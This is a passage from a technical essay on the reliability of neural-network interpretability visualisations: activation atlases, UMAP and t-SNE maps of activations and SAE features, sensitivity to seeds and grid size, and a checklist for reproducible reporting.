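The direction is consistent, but the recommended perplexity depends heavily on r. For the 864 cells, it falls from 120 to 60 when r goes from 5 to 10. The best perplexity for the full data shouldn't depend on r, yet it moved from 40 to 50 by chance, so a difference between 50 and 60 means little. The method can also discard a small but real difference between classes, as can running PCA before making a map.

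Even scores designed to find unreliable points can be unstable. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* scores each cell by how similar its neighbours on the map are to its neighbours in the data, and recommends the settings with the fewest dubious cells. *MEDAL* reran scDEED with three seeds on the same maps, and the recommended settings changed because the method uses random reference data for comparison. Any method that chooses settings automatically therefore needs to be tested with several seeds too.

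Some scores for choosing settings use class labels. Liao and colleagues, for example, consider the error of a classifier trained on the map. Minimising this error selects the settings under which the classes look most separate, so the resulting map can't be used as evidence that the layer separates them. Anyone who wants to make that claim should choose the settings without the labels, or tune them on a different layer and keep them fixed.

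## Checking a pipeline with several choices at once

Some pictures combine optimised images with a map, and then a change to any setting of either can change the result. The best-known example is the activation atlas, a map that shows a small optimised image in each region instead of dots. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built atlases for GoogLeNet in these steps:

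1. Run one million random ImageNet training photographs through the network. From each, keep the activation vector at one random position away from the edges. In the layer mixed4c, this vector has 512 numbers.
2. Lay out the million vectors in two dimensions with UMAP.
3. Draw a grid over the layout.
4. Average the vectors within each cell to get a vector v.
5. Optimise an image for each v and put it in the cell.
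6. Label the cell with the class that its activations support most. The estimate of this support is the activation vector's dot product with the gradient of the class logit, averaged over the cell.

If h is the activation vector that the image produces at one position, the objective in step 5 is

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h · v) · cosⁿθ

where θ is the angle between h and v. The cosine favours images that match the direction of v over images that merely produce large activations. For example, take a v of length 1. An image with an h of length 10 and a cosine of 0.5 has a dot product of 5, and one with a length of 6 and a cosine of 0.8 has 4.8. The dot product alone favours the first image, but with n = 1 the scores are 2.5 and 3.84.

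### What a different choice would change

The atlas can show only what is in the sample. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough. But in a sample of that size, a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 activations would appear about once, and averaging the activations in its cell would hide it.

As with images of single channels, later layers show more complex things, and they can also seem to merge things that earlier layers show separately. Sand and water have separate images in mixed4c but share one in mixed5b, the last layer before the logits. The network may have combined them, since neurons in mixed5b have larger receptive fields. But a cell that contains both sand and water activations would give the same kind of image. Looking at the individual activations in the cell would distinguish the two explanations.

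Each layer also has its own layout, so similar features can appear in unrelated places on different layers' maps. Carter and colleagues describe a vague "mammalian" area in mixed4a that becomes sharper "peninsulas" by mixed4e. Some of this change in shape could come from UMAP. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) made the maps of different layers easier to compare by starting them from the same coordinates. *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024) fitted UMAP to data from one person and reused the fitted map for seven others. Reusing a map makes positions comparable, but it can't show whether another seed would have produced a different map.

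In an atlas, the layout seed also affects which activations are averaged together. Rotating a map by 45° leaves its Procrustes distance to the original at zero, but the grid then divides the map differently, so different activations share a cell. A more suitable test for an atlas computes, for each activation, the cosine similarity between its cell's average under one seed and its cell's average under another. This test requires no alignment or images.

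Grid size affects the result much as bin width affects a histogram. A million activations spread evenly over a 20 × 20 grid give 2,500 per cell, and an 80 × 80 grid gives about 156. Carter and colleagues warn that a poor choice can hide important features in the averages. Shifting the grid by half a cell is another simple test, because a real feature shouldn't depend on where the lines fall. Distant outliers, like those that Ning and colleagues found on maps of LLaMa's activations, are a bigger problem on a gridded map than on an ordinary one. If they stretch the layout to ten times its width and height, a 20 × 20 grid may put nearly all the activations in about four cells.

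Trying every combination soon takes a lot of computing time. Three layers, five layout seeds, three grid sizes and two regularisers give 90 atlases. At 400 cells per atlas and 25 seconds per image, generating them all would take 250 hours, so it makes sense to compare the cell averages first and optimise images only for the layouts and grids that pass.

### Averages of unlike activations

Suppose one neuron detects cats and another detects cars, and a cell contains activations from 100 photographs, 50 of (10, 0) and 50 of (0, 10). Their average is (5, 5). The image that best matches this direction activates both neurons equally, so it might show a cat merged with a car, although none of the photographs contains both.

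The average has a length of 7.1 instead of 10, which suggests that the activations point in different directions. But the length of v doesn't affect which image scores highest under the objective in step 5, because doubling v doubles the score of every image. So the cat-car can look just as definite as an image made from 100 identical activations.

Grid squares that mix unlike activations are probably common. In the dispute over single-cell maps, t-SNE and UMAP kept at most 40% of a cell's true nearest neighbours, and a grid square covers more than the nearest neighbours. One way to find mixed squares is to scale every activation vector to length 1 and compute the length R of their average. R is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 0.71 if they form two equal groups at right angles. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so even unrelated vectors can have a fairly high R. The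 baseline for a square is therefore the R of random sets of the same size from the whole layer.

A second check passes the finished image back through the network. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) describes doing this for each cell of a single-feature atlas and colouring the image's border by the feature's activation. In an ordinary atlas, one can compare the vector the image produces with v and with the cell's real activations. For the cat-car, that vector would have a cosine similarity of 1 with v but only 0.71 with the nearest real activation.

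Carter and colleagues considered replacing the grid with a clustering method such as k-means, whose averages lie close to groups of real activations by definition. They kept the grid partly because the clustered images looked worse and were harder to interpret. This supports using the grid for browsing, but it doesn't show that the grid's images represent the layer better.

### Two tests of what people read from atlases

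The most convincing evidence for atlases comes from predictions that Carter and colleagues tested on photographs. In an atlas comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale made the network classify it as a "great white shark". Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images, and the classification changed to the intended class for about two in five images. They also compared each patch with random noise to check whether it worked simply by covering the animal. But they selected the comparisons and say that not every pair of classes yields a working patch, so the result doesn't show how often an interpretation of an atlas is correct.

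In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made atlases for a ViT that classifies microscope images of tissue. They used t-SNE for the layout and mostly used layer 14 of 24, because earlier layers showed simple features and later ones gave fragmented results. Their objective was the squared distance ‖h − v‖², which takes the length of v into account.

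Four pathologists then named the tissue or cancer in each image. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.58 for atlas images of tissue types, 0.82 for broad cancer groups and 0.11 for finer cancer types. The tissue atlas had a 10 × 10 grid and the cancer atlases had 20 × 20 grids, so grid size could explain part of the difference between tissue and cancer, but it can't explain the drop from 0.82 to 0.11 because both of those scores came from 20 × 20 grids.

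Gustav and colleagues attribute this drop to cancers that look alike, and the pathologists also agreed less on real images of the finer types. Averaging may have added to the drop. Each cell is labelled with its most common class, so a cell with 51% colon cancer and 49% rectal cancer counts as colon, while its image represents both. The network could separate the two perfectly in layer 14 and still produce that image if t-SNE placed them together. Repeating the test with only those cells in which one class makes up, say, 90% of the activations would show how much the mixing matters. The atlases also come from one trained network per task, so the study doesn't show whether retraining would change them.

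### Maps of SAE features

A map can also show a layer's units instead of its responses to inputs. *DORA* (2022) made such maps by giving UMAP a table of distances between units, and related classes of an image classifier formed clusters. Recent studies do the same with SAE features, usually by mapping the decoder vectors dᵢ from which the SAE reconstructs an activation vector h:

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

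where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and b is a constant. Each point on the map is one feature. Neighbouring points should therefore be features that add similar vectors to the layer, which may not be the features that are active on the same inputs.

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to map features from 26 layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B, keeping only those whose automatic descriptions matched a list of everyday concepts. The features formed one dense cluster in early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers and a more integrated shape in later ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model moves from general representations to specialised ones and then combines them.

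They also found that UMAP distorted neighbourhoods. Two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the full space but not on the map. They used a ball mapper graph as a second view, which covers the vectors with overlapping balls and links balls that share features. In the middle layers, it showed many small clusters instead of two large ones. But by default, the program shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features. This also removes links, so some of the fragmentation may come from that limit.

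In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) compared two versions of a classifier that detects suicide risk in online posts. One was trained on real posts, and the other on a mixture that included synthetic posts on underrepresented topics. They trained an SAE on each classifier, mapped its decoder vectors with UMAP and coloured each feature by the topic that activated it most on average. In the second classifier's map, topics such as immigration had more features, in tighter groups. However, the comparison changes the classifier, the SAE and the map at once. Retraining the SAE on the same classifier would show how much the groups change without any new data.

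Ghanadian and colleagues acknowledge that the maps depend on UMAP's settings. They also measure, without using the map, the cosine distance between average feature activations for a topic and for unrelated posts. This distance rose for 11 of 13 topics, for example from 0.178 to 0.513 for relationship problems. But the topic posts were synthetic and the unrelated posts were real, so a classifier trained on synthetic posts might separate the two groups by style, which would also increase the distance.

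Decoder vectors may also be too dissimilar for a useful map. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the SAEs for one model of gene activity had 4,608 features per layer in 1,152 dimensions. The average absolute cosine similarity between features was 0.033 to 0.040, compared with about 0.024 for random directions. Most squared distances between unit-length vectors are then close to 2, and small changes can rearrange a map of nearly equidistant points. Averages can hide a few close neighbours, which are worth checking separately. In a random dictionary of this size, a feature's nearest neighbour would have a cosine similarity of about 0.11. If the real nearest neighbours are no more similar than that, the neighbourhoods on the map mean little.

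Kendiukhov also grouped features by how often they were active together, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Two features that are each active at 1% of positions, and both active at 0.5%, have a PMI of log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6, even if their decoder vectors are at right angles. A map based on co-activation can therefore look entirely different from a map of decoder vectors, and both can be correct. Grouping features by co-activation gave between 6 and 12 modules per layer, many with a clear biological theme.

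### Features that depend on the training seed

The points on these maps can themselves change when someone retrains the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE, so only the random initial weights differed. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own.

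On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of the others) and about 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%). Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size. After ten times as much training, about 8% of features were still unstable.

Unstable features may still represent something real. Suppose three features in one SAE point along three axes, and another SAE finds these directions instead:

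(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

They also have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. But the highest cosine similarity between an old feature and a new one is 2/3, below the threshold of 0.7, so none of the three features recurs, although both sets span the same space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in the real SAEs. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features described another SAE's unstable features almost as well as its own. But the space had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so two such spaces would overlap a good deal by chance. The researchers also say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

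This makes a claim about a single point on a map of decoder vectors weaker than a claim about a region. It also complicates comparisons between layers. In GPT-2, about 22% of features were unstable in layer 4 but only 3% in layer 10. Kendiukhov found that only 2–3% of features matched a feature in the next layer, but each layer had its own SAE, so some features could lack a match because of retraining rather than depth. Matching two SAEs trained on the same layer would provide the missing baseline.

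A readable label does not show that a feature will recur when the SAE is retrained. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features still received convincing automatic descriptions, but hardly any were stable. A practical check is to train four more SAEs and colour each point by how many of them contain a matching feature. A feature with a 95% chance of recurring in each SAE appears in all four 81% of the time, and one with a 50% chance does so only 6% of the time. If the groups disappear when only the recurring features remain, they depended on one training run.

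### A full check with 1,200 images

For optimised images, a factorial check varies several choices in all combinations, which extends the comparison of distances within and between units. Take three layers, 20 units from each, four settings and five seeds per combination:

3 × 20 × 4 × 5 = 1,200 images

The settings could be a total variation penalty at two strengths and random transformations at two strengths. At 25 seconds per image, the check takes about 8.3 hours on one graphics card. That speed is realistic for MACO, which took 23 to 28 seconds in tests by Görgün and colleagues. VITAL took two to three minutes for an inner unit, so the same check would take 40 to 60 hours.

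The images must then be turned into comparable numbers. One option is to run each image through a second network and scale its activation vector to length 1. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances from all 1,200 vectors to their average. It divides as follows:

1. For the seed's share, add up the squared distances from each vector to the average of its group of five, which has the same unit and setting.
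2. For the unit's share, compare each unit's average with its layer's average.
3. For the layer's and setting's shares, compare their averages with the overall average.
4. Divide what remains into setting × layer, which measures how far a setting affects the layers differently, and setting × unit, which does the same for units within a layer.

In steps 2 and 3, each squared distance counts once for every image in the average. The shares then add up to exactly 100% because every combination has the same number of images. The percentages in this table are invented:

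| Source of variation | Independent comparisons | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 2 | 12% | 2% |
| Unit within its layer | 57 | 30% | 6% |
| Setting | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Setting × layer | 6 | 6% | 3% |
| Setting × unit | 171 | 14% | 16% |
| Seed | 960 | 18% | 28% |

Part of each share arises by chance, and this part is larger in rows with more comparisons. In pipeline A, the seeds contribute 18%/960 ≈ 0.019% per comparison, so seed differences alone would give setting × unit a share of about 3.2%, well below the 14% in the table. The layer row needs a different baseline because only 20 units represent each layer. Units contribute 30%/57 ≈ 0.53% per comparison, so random differences between units would give the layers a share of about 1.1%, compared with 12% in the table.

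In pipeline B, the images mostly reflect the settings. The average squared distance between two images of the same unit under different settings is about twice that between images of two units in the same layer under one setting. In pipeline A, it is still 11% larger. Comparing units there is reasonable only if everyone uses the same setting, and images from two papers with different settings can't be compared.

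The two mixed rows matter most for claims about depth or single units. A large plain setting share may mean only that one setting makes every image smoother. A large setting × layer share means that the apparent difference between layers depends on the setting, so a claim about depth should hold under all four settings. If the setting × unit share is large, claims about single units need the same test.

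The shares also depend on which units and settings were checked. Using twenty very different units raises the unit share, and using four nearly identical settings lowers the setting share. The shares are also averages, so one unit can be unreliable in an otherwise good pipeline. For SAE features, the SAE's training seed can't simply be added as a fifth factor, because an unstable feature has no counterpart in SAEs trained with other seeds. It is better to test first whether each feature recurs in those SAEs, and to report which of the 60 units passed.

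### A version that takes an hour and a half

Three layers, eight units per layer, two settings and three seeds give 144 images, which take one hour to generate at 25 seconds each. The two settings should differ as much as reasonable practice allows. Three seeds can easily miss a facet, so the unit that matters most to the claim should also be run with 30 seeds under each setting, which takes another 25 minutes. None of this tests faithfulness, so a few of the images should also go through the layer-by-layer comparison with photographs.

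For an atlas, the useful check that takes the least compute needs very few images. A researcher can make five layouts with different seeds, apply two grid sizes to each, compute R for every cell, and compare the cell averages across layouts. Only the cells that the claim mentions then need optimised images.

### What to report

Someone who wants to repeat the picture needs the following, as far as it applies:

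- the network and its exact weights, the layer, and whether the activations come from before or after the nonlinearity
- how many units the researchers examined and how they chose the ones shown
- for SAE features, the type of SAE, dictionary size, sparsity, amount of training data, training seed, and the share of features that recur in other runs
- the dataset, the number of inputs, the positions or tokens sampled, and anything left out, including outliers
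- any averaging, rescaling or PCA before the map, and the distance measure
- the projection program and its version, all its settings, the starting layout, the seed and the number of processor threads
- the grid's size and position, the number of activations in each cell, and R for each cell
- the objective, parameterisation, image size, optimiser, learning rate, number of steps, transformations and regulariser strength
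- the number of seeds run, the number shown and the rule for choosing between them
- the settings that the researchers tried and rejected, with the reason

Publishing the activation vectors, map coordinates, cell memberships and finished images is as important as publishing the list, because the same seed doesn't always reproduce a UMAP layout or an optimised image. With these files, others can test a claim even if they can't regenerate the picture exactly.
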